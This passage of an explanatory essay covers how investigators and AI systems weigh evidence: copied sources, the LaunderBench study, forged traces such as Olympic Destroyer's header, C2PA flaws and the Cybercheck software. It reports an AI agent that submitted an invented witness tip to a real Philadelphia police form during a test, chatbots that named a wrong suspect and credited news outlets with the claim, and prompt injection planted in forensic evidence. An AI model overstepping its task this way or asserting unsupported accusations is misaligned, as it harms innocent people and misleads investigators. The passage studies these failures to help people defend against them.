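A repost can add a little evidence if the person checked the claim first. Someone who passes on 90 per cent of true accusations and 60 per cent of false ones is 1.5 times as likely to repost a true accusation as a false one. Posts can also be dependent when nobody copied anybody. If five strangers each notice that Mallinson looks like a man the police briefly detained, their posts are dependent because they all reacted to the same resemblance.

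Chatbots can make one source look like several. Grok gets some of its information from posts on X, and it posted there that "the suspect, Michael Mallinson, was apprehended at the scene". Other Grok replies described the link as unconfirmed or discredited. NDTV reports that Grok also attributed the claim to CNN and the *New York Times*. A reader who believed this would have counted both outlets as extra evidence, when the chatbot was probably repeating the rumour. CBS News found ten Grok posts that named the wrong suspect. Grok's replies eventually acknowledged the mistake, but by then other users were spreading the wrong name and face.

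Being mentioned often can also put an innocent person at risk. CBS News found that Google's AI Overview identified Hunter Kozak, the last person to ask Kirk a question, as the man the FBI was looking for. Google gave much the same explanation as it later did for the errors about Ashley MacIsaac. Kozak's name probably appeared in many accounts of the shooting, and a system that relied on how often a name appeared alongside mentions of the event could have mistaken a witness for the suspect.

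### Testing whether models notice copies

In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested whether language models mistake copies for independent support. They wrote 100 scenarios about invented subjects so that a model couldn't answer from memory. Each scenario gave the model a question, five web pages and a list of which pages cited which. The pages agreed on the answer, but all of them ultimately depended on one weak source, such as an anonymous guess on a forum or a piece of satire. In 96 matched controls, at least two independent primary records supported the same answer. The researchers instructed the model to say how well established the answer was.

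Seven of the twelve models presented the weakly sourced claim as established in 29 to 96 per cent of scenarios. The other five did so in 0 to 5 per cent, but they accepted 79 to 100 per cent of the controls, so they weren't doubting everything. When the six worst models accepted a weak claim, they cited agreement between sources 79 per cent of the time.

In a further test, Jiao and colleagues isolated the effect of citation links by writing 100 pairs of scenarios in which every page had the same neutral style. The scenarios in each pair differed only in two links, which traced the claim back to either one origin or two. A model that used the links should have accepted the claim more often when it had two origins.

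| Model | Weak claims accepted in the main test, out of 100 | Links-only test: accepted with one origin, out of 100 | Links-only test: accepted with two origins, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 98 | 98 |
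| o3 | 5 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus responded strongly to the links. Haiku and Sonnet had done almost perfectly in the main test, but they accepted most of the claims that came from a single, neutrally worded source. Their earlier caution must have come mainly from the wording of the weak source, which often showed that the claim was a guess. The impostor account that named Mallinson did not present its claim as a guess.

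Jiao and colleagues collected the models' answers in June and July 2026. Newer models are available and may do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they tested separately, accepted none of the weak claims in the main test. In the links-only test, it accepted 18 claims with one origin and 99 with two origins.

The percentages also depend on which model drafted the scenarios. Five of the seven poor performers were commercial models, and they accepted an average of 67 per cent of weak claims on the original set, which Claude Opus drafted. On smaller sets drafted by o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, their average fell to 31 and 39 per cent respectively. The same commercial models did well or badly on every set, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

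A small test with real cases had similar results. The researchers collected 20 false or unsupported claims that had spread from page to page on the web. When given only the pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 as established and Claude Opus presented one, although Opus recalled that some had been debunked. For ten of the claims, the researchers then added the old, unsourced version of the Wikipedia article where the claim had first appeared. GPT-4o-mini presented seven of these ten as established both with and without the article. In six of the ten cases, the Wikipedia article later cited pages that had taken the claim from Wikipedia.

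### How warnings get lost

In a larger investigation, one AI agent may read the sources and write a summary for a second agent that never opens them. Jiao and colleagues reproduced this arrangement with GPT-4o in both roles. When they asked it to label the evidence, it marked 97 of the 100 weak claims as weakly sourced or circular. But when it had to answer from its own summary alone, it presented 76 of the 100 as established. Attaching its label to the summary reduced that number to three.

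Four OpenAI models that received correct labels from Claude Opus accepted none of the weak claims and all of the well-supported ones. They were just as obedient when the label was wrong. In another run a weaker model labelled 41 of the weak claims as independently supported, and the four models went on to present those claims as established in 159 of 164 answers. A label can therefore preserve a sound judgment, but it will pass on a bad one too. (How to word such a label is a separate problem.)

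An agent also can't report a source's uncertainty if it sees only copies that leave it out. In a trial with 30 scenarios, Jiao and colleagues removed the original source and left only copies that stated the claim confidently. GPT-4o-mini presented 23 of the claims as established, and Claude Haiku presented five. When the original was included and its uncertainty stated, GPT-4o-mini had accepted two claims and Claude Haiku none.

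On social media, the original post often disappears. The Fox 11 Reno account deleted its posts about the Kirk shooting. DiResta's *The Rumor Mill and the Propaganda Machine* describes how some people who had falsely accused a student of a campus shooting quietly deleted their posts after police identified somebody else. An agent that searches a week later may find hundreds of copies but not the original. Posts also rarely cite their sources as clearly as the pages in LaunderBench do, so the agent would have to infer who copied whom from shared wording, shared mistakes and the order of posting. If it can't, it has no basis for multiplying the ratios.

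## Forged and planted traces

Most of the errors described so far were accidents, which can affect any record. Forgers choose which records to falsify, and they have the most reason to choose the kinds that investigators trust.

Suppose that a certain trace always matches the culprit and matches an innocent person by accident once in a million cases. Its likelihood ratio is 1,000,000. Now suppose that when the suspect is innocent, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the real culprit planted the trace to incriminate them. The ratio falls to about 100:

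1 / (0.01 + 0.000001) ≈ 100

A more precise test would reduce only the second number in the brackets, so it would barely change the result. The first number depends on who would have gained from a forgery and who could have made one. It is probably negligible for most child benefit claimants, and large when the suspects are rival intelligence agencies.

### Who could have written it

Traces differ in who is able to create or change them.

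| Who can write the trace | Examples | If it incriminates the suspect | If it clears the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | A social media account in the suspect's name; a copy of published program code | Weak, because an enemy could have made it | Weak, because the suspect or a friend could have made it |
| The suspect, or someone with access to the suspect's devices | File dates; browsing history; a photo's metadata | Fairly strong if nobody else had access | Weak |
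| Only an independent service | A phone company's mast records; a bank's payment records | Strong | Strong |

Even an independent service records only what reaches it. A man who wants an alibi can't edit the phone company's records, but he can give his phone to a friend who is travelling to another city. Heinzl and Nissl make the same point about computers, where a trustworthy log will accurately record an intruder changing file dates by ordinary means. If the intruder controls every source of records, investigators can't learn from those records what the intruder left out.

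### Altered dates

Changing a file's dates to mislead people is called timestomping. Suppose an employee writes a memo on 12 June warning of a faulty machine, and sets its modification date to 3 March so that she seems to have written it before an accident in April. If the office server keeps a log of file changes that she can't edit, the log will still show that somebody wrote to the file on 12 June.

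The mismatch doesn't prove that she lied. Heinzl and Nissl want investigators to first rule out clock errors, confusion between two files, and ordinary operations that preserve an old date. For instance, unpacking an archive often gives a file the date it had when somebody packed it.

Matching dates prove little if one person controlled all of them. The employee could also backdate her earlier drafts and the folder that holds them, so that everything agrees. An attacker may also be able to shift a computer's clock from outside by interfering with the service that sets it, which would give new log entries the wrong time. Investigators need evidence outside the employee's control, such as a supplier's price that appears in the memo but was first published in May.

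### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, a destructive program that became known as Olympic Destroyer hit computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, shortly before the opening ceremony. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), it shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi, and took the Olympics website offline, so visitors could not print tickets. It also disabled gates and lifts at ski resorts. Within days, different research teams had linked the program to Russia, China and North Korea.

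The case against North Korea looked strongest. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, used its software for finding similar malware to check the program's file-wiping component. The software found a perfect match with files from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, and no match with any other file known to the company.

The match was in the Rich header, a block of metadata that Microsoft's programming tools add to the programs they build. It lists the tools, and their versions, that produced the parts of the program. Two programs with the same list probably came from the same set-up. Few people would think of forging the header, because Microsoft has never officially documented it.

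Kaspersky's researchers then compared the header with the code and described the results on Securelist, the company's research site. The header listed the tools of Visual Studio 6, which Microsoft released in 1998. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist then, and it contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When the researchers built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version, its header was completely different, because somebody had copied the original program's header from a Lazarus file.

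Windows ignores this header when it runs a program, so the attackers could replace it without breaking anything. The code was harder to disguise because it had to work. Somebody in France uploaded a second copy of the wiper to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack, and that copy had a genuine header. Its build time was shortly after the attack on the hotels began, and Securelist suspects that the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge the header. They could have faked the build time, but not the time the scanning service received the file.

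Kaspersky's accounts differ on how much the forgery fooled its staff. The press release describes a "preliminary conclusion" that Lazarus was responsible, while the technical article says that the match "felt like a false flag from the beginning". The researchers looked again partly because other facts didn't fit Lazarus. Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* notes that Lazarus protected its hidden components with passwords of 30 or more characters, whereas this program used "123". Another mismatch was the presence of the North Korean leader's sister at the ceremony.

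Other clues pointed to different groups. Cisco Talos, another security research team, found a file name and a wiping method similar to those of a Lazarus offshoot, but both were public knowledge, so anyone could have imitated them. About 18.5 per cent of the code matched a tool used by APT3, a group other researchers had linked to China, but that tool was based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download. An investigator who multiplied the likelihood ratios for the Lazarus clues would have been wrong, because one author had put them all in the same program.

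Showing that the header was forged did not reveal who had forged it. Lazarus could have planted a clumsy copy of its own header to make it look as if it had been framed, although Kaspersky thought this unlikely. Kaspersky also noticed that the attackers had used internet services favoured by Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, but warned that somebody might be framing Sofacy too.

In October 2020 Britain blamed a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) says that the unit tried to pose as North Korean and Chinese hackers. It puts the probability that the unit was responsible at 95 per cent or more, but doesn't give the evidence for that figure. On the same day the United States announced charges against six GRU officers. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU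 Officers Charged* (2020) lists two of them as accused of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer, and notes that the charges are only accusations. The unit is better known as Sandworm, and researchers usually treat it as separate from Sofacy. If the two governments are right, the clue that pointed to Sofacy was also misleading.

### What a signed photograph shows

Ordinary photo metadata is easy to edit. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has developed a standard for records that are harder to falsify. A camera that follows it works roughly like this:

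1. The camera calculates a hash from the image file, a short code that will almost certainly be different if anyone changes the data.
2. It puts the hash in a record with statements about the picture, such as the time and the device.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A digital certificate vouches for the key.
4. Later, a checking program recalculates the hash, tests the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities.

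A valid signature shows that the protected data has not changed since somebody with access to the key signed it. C2PA says that provenance information alone can't establish whether a picture is true or accurate. If Mara Lind's phone had signed her photo of the station platform, investigators would have good evidence that nobody had edited the image afterwards. They still wouldn't know who was holding the phone, or whether it was pointing at a platform or at a screen showing one.

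Nikon added the C2PA standard to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could sign a picture that included an image from a camera without C2PA. Adam Horshack, the photographer who found the flaw, then got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The cryptography worked as designed, but the camera had signed a false statement about the picture's origin.

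PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Nikon suspended the service and told users it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Genuine photos also lost their proof of origin, so a revoked certificate is not evidence that a particular picture is fake.

Revoking a certificate works only if the checking program looks for the revocation. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the revocation to November 2025 and reports that one of Adobe's checking tools still labeled the signature on a fake image valid more than six months later. Another approved tool labeled it invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The standard makes the check optional to protect users' privacy. C2PA (2025) recommends that the record include proof that the certificate was valid at the time of signing, but that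 might not have helped here, because Horshack's camera signed the pug image before Nikon's revocation.

Golaszewski and colleagues also found that Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photo's coordinates outside the signed data. When they changed the coordinates, an approved tool showed the false location without a warning. They could also replace the independent timestamp that is supposed to show when a file was signed. An unaltered image from an Arizona government trial passed the checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later. The researchers advise against relying on the system for legal evidence yet. Some of their suggestions have since gone into the standard and the Pixel.

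Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, is more optimistic but accepts some of the same limits. Its report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence results without secure hardware. The report also describes "reversal" attacks, which make real pictures look fake or fake ones look real. For example, someone might use an AI tool to retouch an unimportant corner of a genuine photo. The signed record would correctly mention AI, and a website that displayed only an "AI" label would lead people to dismiss the whole picture. An investigator should therefore read the full record to see what changed and where.

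A missing record, like missing metadata, is not suspicious in itself. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats the origin of a picture without a record as unresolved.

### Light and shadow

Someone who changes only a photo's date leaves the light in the picture unchanged. At midday in London, a two-metre post casts a shadow about 1.1 metres long on 21 June and 7.4 metres long on 21 December.

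Zhang and Wang cite the 2018 program that checks shadows and a 2022 system by Padilha and colleagues that learned to check whether a picture is consistent with its claimed time and place. The 2022 system raised accuracy at detecting altered timestamps from 59.0 to 81.1 per cent, so nearly one judgment in five was still wrong.

Such checks expose big lies better than small ones. Around the March equinox, moving the date by one day changes the post's midday shadow by less than four centimetres, and an investigator estimating its length from a photo could easily be off by more than that. Both systems are also older than today's best image generators. A forger who creates the whole picture can try to make the shadows match the false date, so consistent shadows are weaker evidence that a photo is genuine than inconsistent shadows are evidence that something is wrong.

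### Traces that no one person controls

The best protection is to compare records kept by unconnected parties. A colleague with full control of the dental practice's server could frame Mara Lind by adding the login, the export of the patient list and matching file dates. If each entry had a likelihood ratio of 50, multiplying them would give 125,000. But if there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that a colleague had forged all three, the combined ratio could not exceed 1,000, however many more entries the server held.

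A record from Lind's broadband provider could raise that limit. If the provider logs connections and recorded one to the practice's server at 02:14, a forger would have had to tamper with the provider's records too, or connect from Lind's home. If a reliable log shows no connection, the server's entry is probably false. An automated investigator can apply this reasoning by listing everyone who could have written each trace. It should not treat traces as independent if one person could have written them all.

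An AI system that reads the evidence adds another risk, because text hidden in the evidence can mislead it. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this and points out that the person under investigation often controls most of the material, and that a third party may want to frame or clear somebody.

The system should therefore treat everything in the evidence as data, and take instructions only from the investigator. If a seized laptop contains a note with instructions to ignore a folder, the system should treat the note as evidence, which may be useful to the investigation. Restricting what the system can do also limits the damage from planted instructions. If it can only read a copy of the evidence, a planted instruction may distort its conclusions but can't make it delete files or contact the suspect.

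These precautions don't detect ordinary false statements. Breitinger and colleagues note that defences designed to detect hidden instructions will miss a false statement that contains none, such as a fabricated chat in which somebody else confesses. To detect the fabrication, an investigator would have to open the chat and ask the messaging company or the other participant whether the conversation took place.

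## Systems that carry out whole investigations

A face search produces a list of candidates, which a detective has to review before taking the case further. Other systems carry out the whole investigation. They choose which records to collect, link them to a person and write the conclusion. The police may see only the final report, which can include a wrong link that a detective might have noticed partway through.

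### Five steps at 95 per cent

Suppose an AI agent working for a police force has to find out who posted a threat. It reads the website's log, converts the time, gets a customer's name from the internet provider, finds that person's other accounts and writes a report. Suppose also that each step goes right 95 per cent of the time, provided that the earlier ones did. The probability that the whole report is right is then:

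0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Nearly one report in four would be wrong, although each step fails only one time in twenty. Longer investigations do worse.

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the right rate for the whole chain only if each rate is measured on cases where the earlier steps succeeded. Developers often test the steps separately and average each one's results over all cases. The rate for the whole chain then depends on how the failures overlap. If five steps each fail in 5 per cent of cases, between 75 and 95 per cent of the reports will be right. The figure is 95 per cent if all five steps fail in the same cases, perhaps because those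 logs are damaged, and 75 per cent if no two steps fail in the same case.

If each step's error rate stays the same, failures with a common cause make a chain of steps more likely to finish without error, but they also make checking less useful. If two agents each get a question wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently, they will both be wrong in only 0.25 per cent of cases. If both run on the same model and misread the same date format, they may both be wrong in nearly 5 per cent, and the second agent's agreement will add almost no evidence.

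A chain can also be more reliable than the formula predicts if later steps expose earlier mistakes. An agent that traces a threat to a house where nobody was home that week could go back and check the time conversion. If checks like this caught and corrected four out of five errors, each step would be 99 per cent reliable and the whole report 95 per cent. But the agent has to treat the contradiction as a warning, and several of the models Wen and Li tested explained contradictions away.

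Without a check that the agent has identified the right person, it may carry out the later steps correctly but on the wrong one. If it has picked the wrong household, everything it finds out about that household can be true, and the more the agent finds, the better the report will look.

### What researchers have measured

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026) measured errors at several linked stages. They used a copy of a Samsung phone that Cellebrite, which makes tools for extracting phone data, had prepared for a contest. The phone belonged to a fictional car thief, and the contest supplied the correct answers.

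GPT-4 read 2,000 rows from the phone's databases and picked out 42 items, such as names, email addresses and times, of which 40 were correct. The researchers' system merged items from the same row into 26 records, of which 24 were correct. It then drew 72 links, such as one between an app and the time somebody used it, and 68 were correct.

Multiplying the three rates gives 83 per cent, but this probably counts some errors more than once. The two bad items may well have caused the two bad records and some of the bad links. The sample is also small enough that the true error rate could easily be three times as high.

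The model made some of the bad links just because two items appeared together. For example, it linked an email address to Twitter, although no log supported the connection. The researchers discovered the errors only when they checked the links against the contest's answers, which a real case doesn't have. Their figure of 100 per cent for the share of relevant evidence found assumes that the model missed nothing, but a missed item could clear the suspect.

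The instructions also told the model to correct inconsistencies in the evidence. In one example, the address in the database begins "heisenbergercarro" and the model's version begins "heisenbergcarro", with a confidence score of 10 out of 10. The difference may be a misprint, because the paper spells the address both ways. But if the model did drop two letters, police who requested records for its version of the address could receive a stranger's.

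Studies of open-source investigation, which relies on public information, contain even fewer numbers. Palmieri and colleagues found only one measured rate of invented output, 4 per cent, for a system that retrieves documents before it answers. They describe the test conditions as favourable and impossible to reproduce. The researchers who built AI agents for this work had tested them only in settings where nobody was trying to mislead the agents.

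Results also depend on the type of test. In one benchmark in the survey, GPT-4o answered 91 per cent of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, compared with an average of 72 per cent for 30 human experts. In another, which followed the stages of an analyst's real work, no model adequately described complex attackers. Newer models may do better on both, but a high multiple-choice score would still be little evidence that a model can do an analyst's work.

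### Cybercheck and Phillip Mendoza

Police forces began buying automated investigations before researchers had measured much about them. On 2 August 2020 two gunmen in Akron, Ohio, fired at a family arriving home by car and killed a 20-month-old boy. Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) describes how detectives came to suspect Phillip Mendoza. They obtained warrants for his phone company's location data and for Google's records of devices near the scene, but neither produced evidence that he had been there.

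Two years later, police received a three-page report from Global Intelligence, a Canadian company that sold software called Cybercheck for as little as $309 a case. Its founder, Adam Mosher, has testified that an investigator enters the details of a case and the software does everything else. More than 700 algorithms are supposed to search public data and assemble a "cyber profile" of a person from names, email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers. The software then reports which wireless networks the profile has been in contact with and infers from this where the person was.

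According to the report, Mendoza's profile had contacted two wireless devices near the scene after 9 p.m. The report stated that this finding was 93.13 per cent accurate, and prosecutors charged him with murder.

His lawyer, Donald Malarcik, noticed that the date was wrong. Somebody at the police department had apparently typed 20 August instead of 2 August, so the report placed Mendoza at the scene 18 days after the shooting. Cybercheck later produced a second report with the right date. Everything else was the same, including the two devices, the time of day and the 93.13 per cent.

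Global Intelligence stood by both reports. An employee told Wired that the same profile and device often turn up at one location on different dates. That could be true of someone who spent every evening on that street, but then his presence on the night of the shooting would be much weaker evidence against him. A simpler explanation is that the date didn't affect the result. If the software would have placed Mendoza there on any date police entered, the likelihood ratio of its report is 1.

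Nobody could find out which explanation was right, because Cybercheck kept no supporting evidence. Mosher has testified that the software doesn't record where its data came from, how it connected items or how it calculated a particular accuracy score. Evidence that an email address belonged to somebody else would supposedly lower the score, but the software would not save that evidence. Mosher said keeping everything would take zettabytes of storage (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), and that a skilled investigator could find the same material online.

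Saving only the pages behind each conclusion would have taken very little space. The program that runs the searches would have to save the pages, because a system's own account of its work can be made up, like the searches Copilot described in the Tow Center's test.

Specialists also doubted that the material was online. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, reviewed Cybercheck reports with a team. He told Wired that an analyst could learn when a device contacted a wireless network only by intercepting the signal or getting logs from the device or the network. Neither the intercepted signals nor the logs are public.

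### One error in 2,900 searches

In November 2022 Mosher testified that Cybercheck had run about 1,900 searches for people's past locations and 1,000 for their current ones since January 2021. He said the person had turned out to be somewhere else in only one of those 2,900 searches.

This is hard to reconcile with Cybercheck's own accuracy figures, which were 93.13 per cent in the report on Mendoza, 97.25 in one in Texas and, according to Mosher, 98.2 in another Akron case. If these figures were typical and mean what they appear to, 2,900 searches should have produced somewhere between 50 and 200 errors. It is also unclear how anyone could have counted the errors. Police usually ask where a suspect was in the past because they don't know, so most wrong answers would never be discovered.

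Several agencies told Wired, or told one another in emails that Wired obtained, about results that were wrong or that they couldn't confirm:

- Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation asked an email provider about an account that Cybercheck had linked to a suspect. The provider replied that the account had never existed. The bureau had submitted more than a dozen cases under a $30,000 trial contract, received no results on many of them and decided not to sign another.
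- In Aurora, Colorado, a report tied a murder suspect to a router at a certain address. The resident had lived there for more than 20 years and had never owned a router with that name.
- An analyst in Mississippi, who was looking for a missing child, said that Cybercheck's information about possible suspects was "completely false".

In a second murder case in Aurora, detectives favoured a different suspect from the one Cybercheck had named. One detective wrote that the company's staff then suggested the two suspects had been driving around together as part of a gang initiation. He doubted this because one of them had repeatedly shot at the other's house. If staff can add a new theory whenever the facts contradict the software's results, they will rarely have to count an error.

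Aurora's police said Cybercheck had helped in two of five cases, although neither had led to an arrest. Global Intelligence told Wired that investigators check its reports by hand and that cases go ahead only on evidence they have verified. The company did not respond to the specific complaints from Aurora and Mississippi.

The claim of one error rests on Mosher's testimony, and his statements about other matters have been hard to confirm. In 2023 he told a Colorado court that he had been an expert witness in two Canadian cases. Canadian prosecutors said he had not testified in one and that the other had never led to charges. The company called this a misunderstanding and said he had felt obliged to mention every kind of involvement with the courts, including written statements.

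### What courts asked for

Before a trial, an American judge can hold a hearing on whether technical evidence is reliable enough for a jury. Lawyers call this a Daubert hearing, after a 1993 Supreme Court decision. The judge typically considers whether anybody has tested the method, how often it is wrong, whether other experts have reviewed it, and whether the field accepts it. Some states, including New York, focus on acceptance in the field.

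There was little evidence for Cybercheck on any of these points. According to a 2024 NBC News article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Mosher first testified that nobody had peer-reviewed the software, and later that the University of Saskatchewan had. When a judge ordered him to produce the review, he supplied a 47-page document that looked like a manual and named no reviewer. The university said that it had a research contract with the company but had not helped write the document, and that the research had not been peer-reviewed.

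In 2023 a New York judge excluded a Cybercheck report because prosecutors had not shown that the method was reliable or well accepted. An Ohio judge excluded another after Mosher refused to disclose how the software worked, saying it was proprietary. Other defendants in Ohio won similar rulings. Malarcik says that experts who saw code in one case found only a few hundred lines for searching public websites, although Mosher had testified that there were a million. Prosecutors appealed several of the exclusions, and in September 2024 an appeals court ruled that a trial court had been wrong to exclude the reports. According to Wired, the appeals court's reasons were unrelated to whether the software works.

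Prosecutors often withdrew the reports before a judge could rule on them. Two days before the hearing in Mendoza's case, they decided not to use Cybercheck, and they later withdrew its reports in three more cases involving four men. In Texas, a report linked a murder suspect, Sergio Cerna, to a wireless printer near the place where police had found the victim's body. By the time of the hearing nobody could find the printer, and the prosecutor dropped the report before the defence could question Mosher. A jury still convicted Cerna, who had sent the victim text messages threatening to burn her car and then her.

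Jurors heard Cybercheck evidence in the murder trials of Salah Mahdi and Adarus Black, and both convictions were upheld on appeal. The defense lawyers had not challenged the software at trial. A senior official in the prosecutor's office said that in the cases that went to trial, detectives had independently found some of the same information. If so, the confirmed parts of the Cybercheck reports added little to what the police already knew, and the rest remained unconfirmed.

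In August 2024 Mendoza pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to between 15 and 20.5 years in prison. The plea makes it likely that detectives had the right man, although innocent people sometimes plead guilty, as Lisa Roberts seems to have done in Oregon. But it is weak evidence that Cybercheck works, because the police had settled on Mendoza before they asked about him. Even a program that placed every suspect at the scene would be right whenever the police had the right suspect.

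The rules of evidence protect a defendant only late in a case, and only if somebody invokes them. Wired found 13 cases in which prosecutors had planned to use Cybercheck at trial, but the Texas hearing was the only Daubert hearing on the software up to that point. No such hearing takes place before police question a suspect, or before a defendant told of a 93.13 per cent match decides whether to plead guilty.

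### Leads that somebody can check

There are still good reasons to want a system that can do what Cybercheck's makers promised. Palmieri and colleagues point out that relevant information may be spread over millions of pages and many languages, far more than analysts can read. The single phone in Khatiwala and colleagues' test held 5,870 database tables. A detective with two days to examine it would probably read the messages and the call log and never open most of the other tables. A program can search them all and may find the one entry that shows where the phone's owner parked.

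A lead can be worth checking even if it is probably wrong. Suppose a program produces 20 independent leads in an old murder case, each with a 10 per cent chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If an officer can check each lead against existing records in an hour, checking them all is a good use of 20 hours, even though about 18 will be wrong. But if checking a lead requires searching somebody's home, police would search about 18 innocent households.

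Investigators also need to see the evidence behind a report before they can check its conclusions. In 2017 a nine-year-old girl disappeared from Illinois, and police accused her mother, who did not have custody, of abducting her. A Cybercheck report later placed the two in Oregon. Sergeant Dan Eichholz told Wired that he could not use it to get a search warrant because it contained no supporting evidence. The girl was found in North Carolina in 2023, after a shop worker recognised her mother from a television programme, and Eichholz then learned that the pair had been living in Oregon until a few months earlier. One correct location doesn't prove that the software worked, but the police could have followed up the report's sources if it had named them.

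Palmieri and colleagues recommend that models collect and sort the material while human analysts remain responsible for verifying it, reporting it and supporting decisions. This is sensible as long as there are enough analysts. When a program produces leads faster than people can check them, the agency comes under pressure to check less, as happened with HMRC's payroll check. Verification is also among the stages that the surveyed studies examined least, so agencies have little research on how many errors their reviewers will catch.

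### An invented witness in Philadelphia

An AI agent that can also send emails, fill in forms or contact people can do harm before anyone reviews its conclusions. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote. It said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

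Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an automated test in which the model invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

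The tip did not affect the investigation. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. But Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in early October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incidents into four categories, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. In one case, a model submitted a tip through a real police form. The company attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle when it should stop, but that doesn't explain the tip well because the model faced no obstacle. Anthropic's reading is that the model was only producing example content and wasn't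 trying to deceive anyone, which would mean it treated the police form as part of an exercise. The company says further analysis may change this view.

The model had not investigated the murder or reached any conclusion about it, so better reasoning about evidence would not necessarily have prevented the tip. Conversely, an agent that names the wrong murderer in a draft does no harm if a detective catches the mistake and deletes it. An agency therefore needs separate safeguards for what an agent concludes and what it can do.

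A false message can also become evidence. If the spam filter had let this one through, the police would have had a record of a witness who did not exist. Another automated investigator summarising the tips in the case might have counted the message as an independent report.

An agent told not to submit anything destructive still has to decide what is destructive. Software outside the model can block all form submissions, but a search box is often a form too, so the block could keep an investigator from searching a court's records. It is more practical to list the forms the agent may submit by itself and have a person approve any others. Anthropic has gone further and, for now, turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It also says it has built tools that blocked all the reported actions in its tests.

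## How an AI investigator should state its uncertainty

A conclusion about a person depends on a chain of inferences, and a single confidence figure doesn't show which link is weak. For example, two reports could each give 59 per cent confidence that someone committed an act. In the first, each of the five steps from record to act has a 0.9 probability of being correct. In the second, four steps have a probability of 0.99, but the step from the account to the person using it has a probability of 0.615. Multiplying the five probabilities gives about 0.59 in both cases.

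The second report is much easier to improve. If investigators found out who was at the keyboard and raised the weak step to 0.99, the total would rise to 0.95. Raising one step of the first report to 0.99 would bring its total only to 0.65. A reader who sees just "59 per cent" can't tell which report they have or what to check next. Cybercheck's figure of 93.13 per cent also didn't show whether the remaining doubt was about the person, the place or the time.

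### What to state for each claim

A report can avoid this problem by giving six pieces of information about every claim that matters. For the claim that Mara Lind logged in to the dental practice's server, they might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the 02:14 login |
|---|---|
| Source | The login log on the practice's server |
| Who could have altered it | Anyone with administrator access to the server |
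| What the investigator inferred | That a person logged in; the log shows only that the server accepted the password |
| Best alternative explanation | A program on Lind's home computer used her saved password |
| What the investigator did not check | Earlier nights in the log; signs of a person at the home computer |
| What would change the conclusion | A login at 02:14 every night would point to a program |

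People can easily leave an inference unstated by wording it as an observation. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, accepts "I found none of the material" as a fact, but not necessarily "None of the material was present". In *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, Casey (2025) gives a digital example, in which an examiner writes that two people did not communicate but knows only that the tools found no messages between them.

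Casey, who teaches digital forensics at the University of Lausanne, also quotes a report from a murder case which claimed that one entry in an iPhone's list of frequent locations put the defendant's phone at the crime scene during the killing. The entry covered a 43-metre radius centred two doors from the scene, so it also included neighbouring homes. Its arrival and departure times could be three minutes to an hour late. The entry supported only the weaker claim that the phone had been near the scene around that time, which might also be true of a neighbour's phone.

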